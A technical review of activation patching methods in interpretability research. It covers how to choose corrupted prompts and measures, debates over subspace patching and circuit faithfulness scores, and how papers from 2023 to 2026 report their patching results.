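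Path patching gives more detail by denoising individual paths. Restoring both the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize". To keep the behaviour while noising everything else, the researcher has to leave those two paths clean, along with the path from the head to the neuron. Denoising can therefore restore the behaviour using only a cross-section of the circuit, but the whole circuit must stay clean to preserve it under noising.

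### What the altered prompt traces

The guide lists several ways to alter the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", whose answer is "Mary". Three of them show how much the choice matters:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, and whether it comes first or second |
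| Mary and John … Mary | John | Which name is the answer, but it still comes second |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All the names, and whether any name is repeated |

A head might signal only that the first name is the repeated one. The first alteration changes its activation by making the second name the repeated one. The second alteration leaves its activation unchanged, so patching with this alteration cannot detect the head in either direction, even if the model depends on it. The third alteration removes the repetition, which suits a confirmatory test but does not show whether a head responds to names, positions or repetition.

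The guide describes the second alteration as moving the names without changing which one is the subject, but its example makes Mary the subject. Someone who followed the description literally would instead write "Mary and John … John", which keeps "Mary" as the answer and changes only its position.

The choice also affects which heads a search finds. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by noising, induction head 5.5 came second with prompts that used three unrelated names, but all four induction heads fell outside the top 26 with prompts that swapped the two names. If the swap applied to every occurrence, as in the second alteration, the repeated name stayed in the same positions, so any signal about position was the same in both runs.

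### Choosing a measure

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, because an extra one takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than any single result. When the measures give different results, they trust the logit difference most, because it is almost a linear function of the residual stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore contributes about 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do, while its effect on probability depends on the starting logits.

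However, the logit difference can rise because a patch damages the model. A corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that makes the model less certain of everything lowers that probability, and the difference between right and wrong answers shrinks. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Run | "Mary" | "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.600 | 0.010 | 4.09 |
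| Corrupted | 0.010 | 0.600 | −4.09 |
| Patched | 0.005 | 0.020 | −1.39 |

The normalised effect is (−1.39 + 4.09) / (4.09 + 4.09) = 0.33, so the patch appears to restore a third of the behaviour, even though it halved the probability of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to catch such cases.

The logarithm of the right answer's probability would have revealed this damage, but it hardly rises once that probability is close to 1. Like probability, it also gives high scores to heads that make names in general more likely. A single logit can keep rising, but its baseline is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged.

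Accuracy and rank change only when an answer crosses a threshold. If ten components each contribute a little, the one that pushes the answer into first place can look like the only one that matters. In the GPT-2 medium plot, the rank of the right answer jumps near layer 15 but shows none of the other changes. Heimersheim and Nanda still consider accuracy suitable for confirmatory patching, which tests whether the circuit gets the answer right.

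Researchers can also use an internal value as the measure. For example, they can record how strongly a name mover head attends to the indirect object and look for the components that control that attention.

### Sufficient and necessary under which conditions?

Heimersheim and Nanda say that patching results apply only to the prompts tested, and they do not claim that a circuit found this way is the smallest possible. For the method's limits, they also refer readers to an earlier post by Nanda, part of which he republished as *How to Think About Activation Patching* (2023). He describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many active on any given input and many others relevant only to rare inputs, so a set of similar prompts can reveal only a small part of it.

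Patching whole components also cannot show whether component A affects the output only through component B, or directly, with B strengthening or weakening the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching to distinguish these cases.

The words "sufficient" and "necessary" can easily suggest more than this. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, labels its noising mode "necessity" and its denoising mode "sufficiency". Yet in the Nobel circuit, the same attention head can be necessary but not sufficient, both, or neither, depending on the corrupted prompt. Besides random words, Heimersheim and Nanda mention corrupted prompts that replace only one of the two words. Applying each of these to the head gives:

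| Corrupted prompt | Restoring the head (denoising) | Corrupting the head (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| Two random words | No effect | "Prize" is lost |
| Random word + "Peace" | "Prize" returns | "Prize" is lost |
| "Nobel" + random word | No effect | No effect |

When "Peace" is still in the corrupted prompt, the head supplies the only missing information, so restoring it is sufficient. When "Nobel" is still there, the head carries the same value in both runs, so it appears irrelevant even though the circuit is the same in all three cases.

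The labels also depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. Copying an activation from "The Colosseum is in" into "The Eiffel Tower is in" is noising if the behaviour under study is answering "Paris", and denoising if it is answering "Rome". If the patch changes the answer from "Paris" to "Rome", that single run is evidence that the component is necessary for answering "Paris" and sufficient for answering "Rome". For closely matched prompts, a researcher can therefore report the two prompts and the direction of copying, and readers can work out which label applies to each behaviour.

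Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object that researchers often describe a patched set of components as the mechanism behind a behaviour. In their view, patching shows only that the intervention changes the output on average over the tested prompts. It does not show that the components are necessary, or that no others could do the same job. They describe testing both directions as a practical step towards supporting the stronger claim.

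They also argue that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on a particular input, so average effects cannot establish it. This is less of an obstacle in neural networks than elsewhere, because the experimenter can rerun the same input with the component changed. But the result still depends on the replacement value and on the state of the other components, which is a harder problem. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives an extreme case in an idealised model. If several components each carry enough information to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but removing any one from the weights may change nothing.

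Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this dependence for the 118 heads outside Wang and colleagues' circuit. Noising these heads with the circuit intact, which is the confirmatory test that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Noising them after corrupting the circuit raised it by 1.08. Whether these heads help or hurt the model therefore depends on whether the circuit is intact, and a score for the circuit measured in only one state cannot show the reversal.

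## Tests of subspace patching and circuit scores, 2023 and 2024

In the guide's examples, a patch replaces a component's whole activation. By 2023, some researchers were instead patching single directions, which are patterns spread over many neurons.

### Patching along one direction

Subspace patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, or along several. Let b be the activation in the run that receives the patch, s the activation in the other run, and v a direction of length 1. The dot product v · b measures how far b extends along v. The patched activation is

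patched = b + (v · s − v · b) v.

The patched activation matches the source activation s along the direction v and the base activation b in every direction orthogonal to v. If the model stores the order of two names along v, the patch should swap that order and change nothing else.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues published in 2023, finds a direction to patch by training a linear alignment map. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) asked whether the model uses the directions that such a search finds.

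An activation made up of two numbers is enough to illustrate their argument. Suppose the first number is −1 for one type of sentence and 1 for the other, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is 0 for every normal sentence, but changing it would affect later layers. Setting it to −1 would make the model answer as if the input were the first type of sentence.

Now patch from the first type, (−1, 0), into the second type, (1, 0):

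| Patched part | Activation after the patch | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (−1, 0) | None, because nothing reads it |
| Second number | (1, 0) | None, because it is 0 in both runs |
| Both numbers | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | The answer changes |

In the last row, v · s is −1/√2 and v · b is 1/√2, so their difference is −√2. Multiplying this by v gives (−1, −1), and adding that to (1, 0) gives (0, −1). The first number differs between the runs but doesn't affect the output. The patch uses that difference to change the second number, which does affect the output, to a value it never has on real input.

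Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. They also built a toy network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output equals x. Only the third number carries the input to the output. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the diagonal of the first two numbers, changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as after patching the third number.

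### The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small

An MLP layer has many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons. A weight matrix converts their values into only 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation, three quarters of the total, cannot affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in the indirect-object circuit. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and name movers in layers 9 and 10 use it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream just after the layer, both at the last token.

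Each patch came from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, so a successful patch should make the model prefer the wrong name. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training.

| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Layer 8 MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
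| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

Patching along the trained direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, yet patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens it. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the two-dimensional example.

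The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Every direction there can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a direction as disconnected if it has no effect on the queries of any of the three name movers. They also calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The cosine similarity between this direction and the trained one was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

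Makelov and colleagues also tested an MLP layer with random weights of similar scale. They kept the real layer in the model and added only the change that a patch caused in the random layer's output. DAS still found a direction, and patching along it lowered the logit difference even more than patching along the original one. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so such an effect cannot show that the real layer has. The result also held for larger subspaces. Patching 100 dimensions of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% after they separated the connected and disconnected parts.

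### Facts and weight edits

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They took 40 pairs of facts from eight relations and trained a direction for each pair, so that patching along it would replace one fact's answer with the other's. The patches often succeeded, but not when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole MLP activation.

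Makelov and colleagues' work on subspace patching offers an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that edits succeed in layers where tracing does not locate the fact. They prove that for any patch along one direction of an MLP's hidden activation, some rank-one weight edit has the same effect on the MLP's output at that token. Conversely, they approximated ROME's edits by a related intervention on a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001 in the layers they plotted.

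An edit can therefore work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact. The close match does not extend to layer 18, where Meng and colleagues' ROME edits generalized best to new wordings, so the explanation is less certain for those edits.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the strength of this evidence and the use of the word "illusion".

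Wu and colleagues' main empirical objection is that patching the MLP direction made the model predict the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also object to measuring success by the fractional fall in logit difference. If a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the remaining probability on the wrong name, the logit difference falls by half but the model's behaviour stays practically the same.

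The change was larger than that suggests. The average logit difference on the test sentences was about 3.3, which means odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% would reduce those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues had also pointed out that four heads write the position signal and three read it, so changing a single component would seldom reverse the answer. Still, a researcher who measured success by changed answers would not have mistaken this direction for the one the model uses.

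The factual patches did change answers, but Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it may fit only that pair. They also object that the experiment tests an uninteresting hypothesis, that the model returns whatever answer the other prompt has. The name direction, by contrast, generalises to new sentences but rarely changes the answer.

Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, and their figures agreed with the original ones. Patching the trained direction produced the required answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They then traced the signal to the attention heads in layer 8. No single head was sufficient, but leaving out head 8.6 or 8.10 reduced accuracy most. Both are among Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads.

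Wu and colleagues also object to the test for disconnected parts. They apply it to the third number in the toy network, which plainly carries the input. The part of this number's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to reject a genuine direction.

The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, but this one has a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the discrepancy, but with a length of 1 the output is 5 and the discrepancy disappears. The misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction affects the network's single output. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

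The rest of the disagreement is about interpretation. Wu and colleagues argue that activations naturally vary along directions that have no effect on later layers, and that a patch that works along such a direction reveals something about the network's geometry. They show that the toy network's misleading diagonal carries a copy of the input in rotated coordinates. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, but they reply that the corresponding rotation in a real transformer would have to mix an MLP with other components that have different functions.

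They also concede that the layer 8 MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel. They consider this unlikely because their argument predicts a working direction in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part and all their signals cancelled. The random-weight test supports their view, and Wu and colleagues do not address that test. Whatever the result is called, it is still better to search in the residual stream, through which all information at a position must pass, and to check a direction by more than its effect on the answer.

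### Six choices in a circuit ablation

Circuit studies face a similar problem, because a score for a circuit also depends on what the researcher does to the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe any ablation of a circuit by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity: how finely to divide the model | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, or smaller features |
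| Component: what to ablate | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (its input to one later component), or a branch (one complete path from input to output) |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt, or a value from a noisy run |
| Token positions | All, or only those that the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Noising or denoising |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it (its complement) |

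Noising everything outside the circuit and denoising the circuit both measure how well the circuit reproduces the model, but noising is stricter. When a researcher denoises the circuit by copying clean values into its nodes, the clean signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Noising all of those edges prevents this.

Miller and colleagues classified seven earlier studies in this way, and no two had used the same method. Four of them illustrate the range:

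| Study | Granularity | Component | Replacement value | Tokens | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, causal tracing | Layers | Node | Clean run | Specific | Denoising | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues, indirect objects | Heads | Node for testing, path for searching | Mean | Specific | Noising | Complement |
| Conmy and colleagues, ACDC | Heads and MLPs | Edge | Corrupted run | All | Noising | Complement |
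| Hanna, Liu and Variengien, Greater-Than | Heads and MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | All | Noising | Complement |

Even this classification is not always simple. Miller and colleagues list the gender-bias study as restoring clean values at all tokens. In its neuron experiments, however, Vig and colleagues copied values from the edited sentence into the original one, and only at the profession word.

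### How the indirect-object score moved

Wang and colleagues had reported that their circuit preserved 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues evaluated the same circuit with a different test.

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. With mean ablation at the specified token positions, the median was well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the edge test best represents what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score. Replacing means with values from individual prompts also lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Some combinations of these methods gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit favoured the wrong name.

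Scores were also higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence and when more prompts were used to compute the mean. The LessWrong version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* reports that a mean over about four prompts is enough to reproduce the original 87%. Its authors suspect that a mean over so few prompts still favours particular wrong names, while a larger sample removes the information as intended.

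A circuit's score also depends on the order of two arithmetic steps. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, then calculated the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. The averages are 2.05 and 1.75, which gives a score of 85%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 500%, which average about 288%. Calculating percentages first also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts, where a few individual values reached tens of thousands of percent.

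Some of those outliers may come from dividing by a logit difference near zero. But the middle half of the per-prompt scores also spanned as much as 50 percentage points. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases using KL divergence, which avoids that division. They found that the circuits for indirect objects and Python documentation behaved differently from the full model even on ordinary inputs from those tasks.

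### Two more circuits

The docstring circuit comes from a four-layer model that Conmy and colleagues also studied. The researchers who found the circuit specified its edges and token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes at all positions. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit gave the right answer much more often if they replaced the ablated values with means than with values from other prompts. Restricting the circuit to its specified positions lowered its scores, which suggests that the model also relies significantly on computation at other positions.

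The third circuit, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, retrieves whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its score depended heavily on the replacement values. Ablating the whole model with means left an accuracy of roughly one third, the same as guessing among the three sports. Ablating it with values from another prompt gave 0%, as did testing the circuit with such values. The other prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so its values carried evidence for a wrong answer.

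A score of 0% therefore shows that this circuit's signal could not overcome the competing one, not that the circuit contains no information about the right sport. Miller and colleagues do not treat the low score as a refutation, because the circuit's discoverers had wanted to find where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

### Which circuit counts as best

Miller and colleagues tested whether the ablation method changes the correct circuit as well as its score. They used two tiny transformers that Conmy and colleagues had also used, both compiled from programs. One transformer computes the fraction of characters up to each position that are x. For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5.

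For the same model and prompts, an edge can correctly be excluded from a circuit under one ablation method and included under another. In one case, an edge carries the input to an attention head, and the head uses only the position of each character. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with one from another prompt preserves the information the head uses, and the edge does not belong in the circuit. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, so the edge is essential under zero ablation.

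This explains why ACDC had done poorly on these two models when it used corrupted activations. Conmy and colleagues had compared its results with the circuits that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues instead used the circuits that resample ablation requires as the reference, ACDC recovered both perfectly. Two other search methods also did so after the researchers adapted them to work on edges.

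The same caution applies to circuits found by hand, which researchers often use to judge automated searches. More than one circuit can also meet Wang and colleagues' criteria. Niels and Iván show in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* that a circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal by those definitions and still contain a smaller circuit that is all three.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit depends on the ablation method as well as the prompts, and that a faithfulness score applies to the combination of a circuit and an ablation method. For the indirect object task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if it should only explain the choice between names. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that mean ablation also requires specifying a dataset, since replacing activations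 with their mean over ordinary web text removes far more information than using their mean over sentences from the task.

Some choices are more constrained. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified by edges needs a test on edges, and one specified at certain token positions needs a test at those positions. Changing the number of prompts used to compute a mean does not change the task, so a researcher can use enough prompts for the score to stabilize. For the remaining choices, Miller and colleagues ask researchers to decide exactly which task the circuit should perform and to describe the whole procedure when they report a score.

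## How papers report patching results since the audits

From 2024, researchers planning a patching experiment could consult Zhang and Nanda's comparison of corruption methods and measures, Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, and Miller and colleagues' analysis of circuit scores. Comparing papers from before and after these audits gives some idea of whether the audits changed what researchers do.

This section compares four studies from 2023, whose tasks later work reused, with seven papers from 2025 and 2026. The later papers were picked by hand to cover different tasks and models and to include some that depart from the audits' advice. A sample chosen this way illustrates practice but cannot show how common any choice is. The earlier group leaves out the many studies that used Gaussian-noise corruption, so it makes older practice look closer to the audits' advice than it was.

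### Four studies from 2023

The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). The researchers used path patching to copy values from prompts whose start year ended in 01 into the clean run. If the war in the clean prompt starts in 1732, a component that normally favours end years after 32 instead favours those after 01, so the model makes more mistakes.

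Because many years are correct answers here, Hanna and colleagues subtracted the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid years, instead of comparing one right answer with one wrong one. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7% on this measure over 10,000 sentences. The standard deviation was 19.3 percentage points, but this describes how the unpatched model varies between sentences and gives little indication of how precise the patching results are. The circuit alone scored 72.7%, and corrupting the circuit while leaving the rest intact gave −36.6%. They also tested other circuits of similar size and location, which did very badly unless they kept a path from the input through the original circuit's heads and MLPs to the output.

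Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak found the docstring circuit, which predicts argument names in Python documentation. They noised the model with activations from three corrupted prompts, each with different names replaced by random words. The first replaced the answer, the second replaced the names before it in the function definition, and the third replaced the names before it in the docstring. They measured the right name's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong name, to separate how the model selects a name from how it predicts that a name comes next.

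They also learned that a seemingly harmless replacement can mislead. When they changed the keyword "param" to "arg", one head behaved differently because it treats "param" specially. *Docstring official*, the documentation for a software version of the circuit, notes that their write-up left some token positions unspecified, so the software includes every position in a range for those cases.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched between questions that differed only in their numbers. They used the relative change in probability, a metric Zhang and Nanda later criticised, but reported the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with log probabilities.

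The main control used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an MLP contributes the result, patching it between these questions should change little. In GPT-J, the MLPs in the second half of the model, at the last token, accounted for 40.2% of the effect of all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale, when the results differed and 4.4% when they were the same.

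The two percentages are not quite comparable. If both questions have the same answer, the formula by Stolfo and colleagues reduces to

effect = ½ (x + 1/x) − 1,

where x is the answer's probability after the patch divided by its probability before. Doubling the probability and halving it both give 0.25. The control therefore measures any disturbance to the answer, whereas the main experiment measures a shift towards a new answer. But the MLPs at the numbers themselves kept a strong effect in the control, so the formula can still register an important component. Two other tasks support the conclusion. The same late MLPs accounted for only 8.7% of the effect when GPT-J retrieved a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it recalled facts.

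The fourth study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), applied patching to Chinchilla, a far larger model than the other three studies used. The researchers patched between multiple-choice questions whose correct answers had different letters. These prompts share a format but not their wording, so they match less closely than prompts made by symmetric token replacement.

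Lieberum and colleagues measured the right letter's logit minus the mean logit of A, B, C and D. Since the mean includes the right letter, this equals three quarters of the gap between the right letter's logit and the average wrong letter's. Like the logit difference, this measure ignores whatever raises all the options equally, which suited their aim of studying how the model picks a letter, not how it recognises the format. They found 45 components that, patched together, recovered almost all of the model's performance. For comparison, they scored the model against randomly chosen letters. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects in ordinary patching, and they considered interference from mixing activations from two prompts as one possible explanation.

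### Seven papers from 2025 and 2026

The later papers study a wider range of behaviours. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) examines how assigning a model a persona, such as "good student" or "Asian student", changes its answers to multiple-choice questions. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looks for the components that make a model cite a document in its prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) examines how a model picks up an abstract pattern from examples. *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) studies how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's written reasoning.

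Two papers patch models other than ordinary language models. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) patches models that read values from bar charts, and *Explaining the Explainer* (van Breda and Acar, 2026) patches a transformer that writes equations to fit data. The seventh paper, *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), speeds up path patching by first discarding heads that seem irrelevant. It tests the method on five older tasks, including indirect object identification, Greater-Than and docstrings.

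| Study | Altered input | Replacement value | Direction | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Start year ends in 01 | Altered prompt | Noising | Probability of valid minus invalid years |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | Random words for argument names | Altered prompt | Noising | Logit difference from the highest wrong name |
| Stolfo and colleagues | Other numbers | Other question | One question into another | Relative change in probability |
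| Lieberum and colleagues | Question with another correct letter | Other question | One question into another | Logit relative to the mean of A–D; loss |
| Poonia and Jain | Other persona | Persona with the right answer | Denoising | Logit relative to the mean of A–D; accuracy |
| Andersen and colleagues | Task-relevant words replaced | Altered prompt | Noising | Logit difference |
| van Dort and Heuss | Irrelevant document | Other run | Both | Normalised logit difference |
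| Wessel | Fewer examples | Run with ten examples | Denoising | Accuracy |
| Niu and colleagues | One property of the chart or question | Original run | Denoising | Normalised difference between whole answers |
| van Breda and Acar | Other operators in the equation | Mean, or altered equations | Noising | Accuracy; logit |
| Im and colleagues | Suggestion added to the prompt | Run without the suggestion | Denoising | KL recovery over a whole response |

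The next table lists notable checks in each paper. A dash does not prove that a paper has none, since appendices often contain more.

| Study | Controls or comparisons | Uncertainty | Audit cited for a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Other circuits of similar size | Standard deviation, unpatched model | Earlier than the audits |
| Heimersheim and Janiak | – | – | Earlier than the audits |
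| Stolfo and colleagues | Pairs with the same result; two other tasks | – | Earlier than the audits |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Random target letters | – | Earlier than the audits |
| Poonia and Jain | Personas with similar meanings | Significance test, unpatched model | Zhang and Nanda; Heimersheim and Nanda |
| Andersen and colleagues | Ordinary pruning | – | Zhang and Nanda |
| van Dort and Heuss | Second dataset | – | – |
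| Wessel | Unrelated donors; random heads | Permutation test for choosing heads | – |
| Niu and colleagues | Unchanged and unrelated positions | Bootstrap intervals | Zhang and Nanda, on sensitivity in general |
| van Breda and Acar | Fully patched model; new equations | – | Zhang and Nanda; Miller and colleagues |
| Im and colleagues | Random positions, when testing attributions | – | – |

### Matched prompts

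Most of the later papers build input pairs that differ in one respect. The chart study changes a single property, such as the height of one bar. When it changes words in the question, the replacements have the same number of tokens. van Dort and Heuss replace a supporting document with an irrelevant one of similar structure and length. Poonia and Jain change only the word for the persona and cite Zhang and Nanda for the claim that this keeps the model's internal state from going off-distribution.

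A well-matched pair of prompts can still lead to a weak inference if the researcher selects the questions by their outcome. Poonia and Jain kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the first persona and wrongly with the second, then copied activations from the first run into the second. When the first persona was neutral, this improved the answers, which they took as a sign that the patched components introduce bias. But the model had answered all of these questions correctly with the neutral persona, so copying its activations was almost certain to help. On questions that the model answered correctly only with the second persona, the same patch might have made the answers worse.

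van Breda and Acar avoid zero and noise values, citing Zhang and Nanda as well as Miller and colleagues, and compare three alternatives. The first is a mean over 1,000 equations. The second averages over versions of the input with other operators, and the third uses only the most closely related operator, such as cosine for sine. They tested how much each replacement disrupts the model when it replaces every component's activation:

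| Target operator | Replacement | Target still ranked first | Target still in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | Mean over many equations | 0% | 0% |
| Sine | Average over other operators | 3% | 24% |
| Sine | Cosine | 0% | 70% |
| Addition | Average over other operators | 16% | 99% |

After the cosine patch, sine usually stays among the top three predictions, presumably because the two inputs are so similar. For addition, the right operator almost always stays in the top three after the averaged replacement, so top-three accuracy cannot show whether a circuit for addition is complete.

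The paper concludes that mean patching scored by accuracy finds working circuits most reliably, but this depends on the test used. Replacing an activation with a mean removes most of the information about the input, so a fall in top-three accuracy is easy to detect. Replacing it with an activation from a closely matched input mainly changes the choice between similar operators, which the logit difference between sine and cosine would measure better.

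### Measures and controls

van Dort and Heuss use the normalised logit difference in the form that Zhang and Nanda recommend. It compares the token that opens a citation with the full stop that would end the sentence. They point out a limitation, that a component can raise this score either by promoting a citation or by suppressing the full stop. Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to inspect the two answers separately would help here.

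The researchers in this study patched in both directions. Corrupting one attention head removed over 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring any single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%. They compare this to an AND circuit.

They also tried to correct the model by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations, which they report as 69%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 87%.

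Niu and colleagues do report intervals. After changing a bar's height by one tick on the axis, they restored either the image positions around the changed top or those in the unchanged body. In one model, restoring the top region recovered 0.783 of the original preference and restoring the body recovered 0.328, a difference of 0.455 (95% interval 0.430 to 0.478). A second model gave a similar difference. This makes it unlikely that patching any part of the bar would have worked equally well, but because the body still recovered about a third of the preference, information about height seems to spread beyond the top.

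Wessel used two other controls, randomly chosen heads and donor prompts with unrelated words. The task was to complete a new instance of a pattern such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first, after seeing examples. With one example, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time. Patching in the relevant heads' activations from a run with ten examples raised its accuracy to 88%.

The donor and the target shared an example, so the patch could have carried the answer itself. Wessel argues against this partly because injecting the answer should have matched the 99% accuracy the model reaches with ten examples, but the patch reached only 88%. This is weak evidence, because interference from the unpatched heads could also keep accuracy below 99%. Donors with the same pattern but entirely different words give a better test. For one group of heads in Llama 3.1-8B, these donors raised accuracy on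 ABA to 83%, the same as donors with shared words. In Gemma, they captured only 69% of the effect, so some of what those heads carry there depends on the particular words.

When the prompt contained no examples, patching the relevant heads with activations from a ten-example run raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%. The improvement therefore depends on which heads are patched.

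### Why some papers use other measures

Logit difference doesn't work well when the model writes a number one digit at a time. If a bar's value changes from 45 to 40, both answers begin with "4", so their logit difference at the first token is zero whatever the patch does.

Niu and colleagues therefore score the whole answer. They feed the model the answer one token at a time and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives each token:

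score(answer) = Σ ln P(token | prompt and earlier tokens of the answer).

They then subtract the wrong answer's score from the right answer's and normalise the difference as in ordinary patching. In an invented example, if the model gives "4" a probability of 0.9, then "5" a probability of 0.8 and "0" a probability of 0.1, the scores of "45" and "40" differ by ln(0.72) − ln(0.09) = ln 8, or about 2.08. For one-token answers, this difference equals the logit difference, so the measure extends Zhang and Nanda's recommendation to longer answers.

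Im and colleagues told models that the writer of a moral dilemma was in the wrong and studied how this affected the models' reasoning, so they had no short answer to score. The suggestion lowered one model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found that only 113 of 500 responses openly acknowledged it. Freely generated responses are also hard to compare because they vary from run to run.

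They instead held one written response fixed and compared the model's predictions at every token, with and without the suggestion in the prompt. Their measure is the share of the gap that an intervention closes:

KL recovery = 1 − (divergence after the intervention) / (divergence before it).

If the average divergence between the two prompts' predictions is 0.20 and an intervention reduces it to 0.08, the recovery is 0.6. This measure catches small changes in wording that a score for the final answer would miss. However, it measures how the model would continue a text chosen in advance, which the model might never have written under the other prompt.

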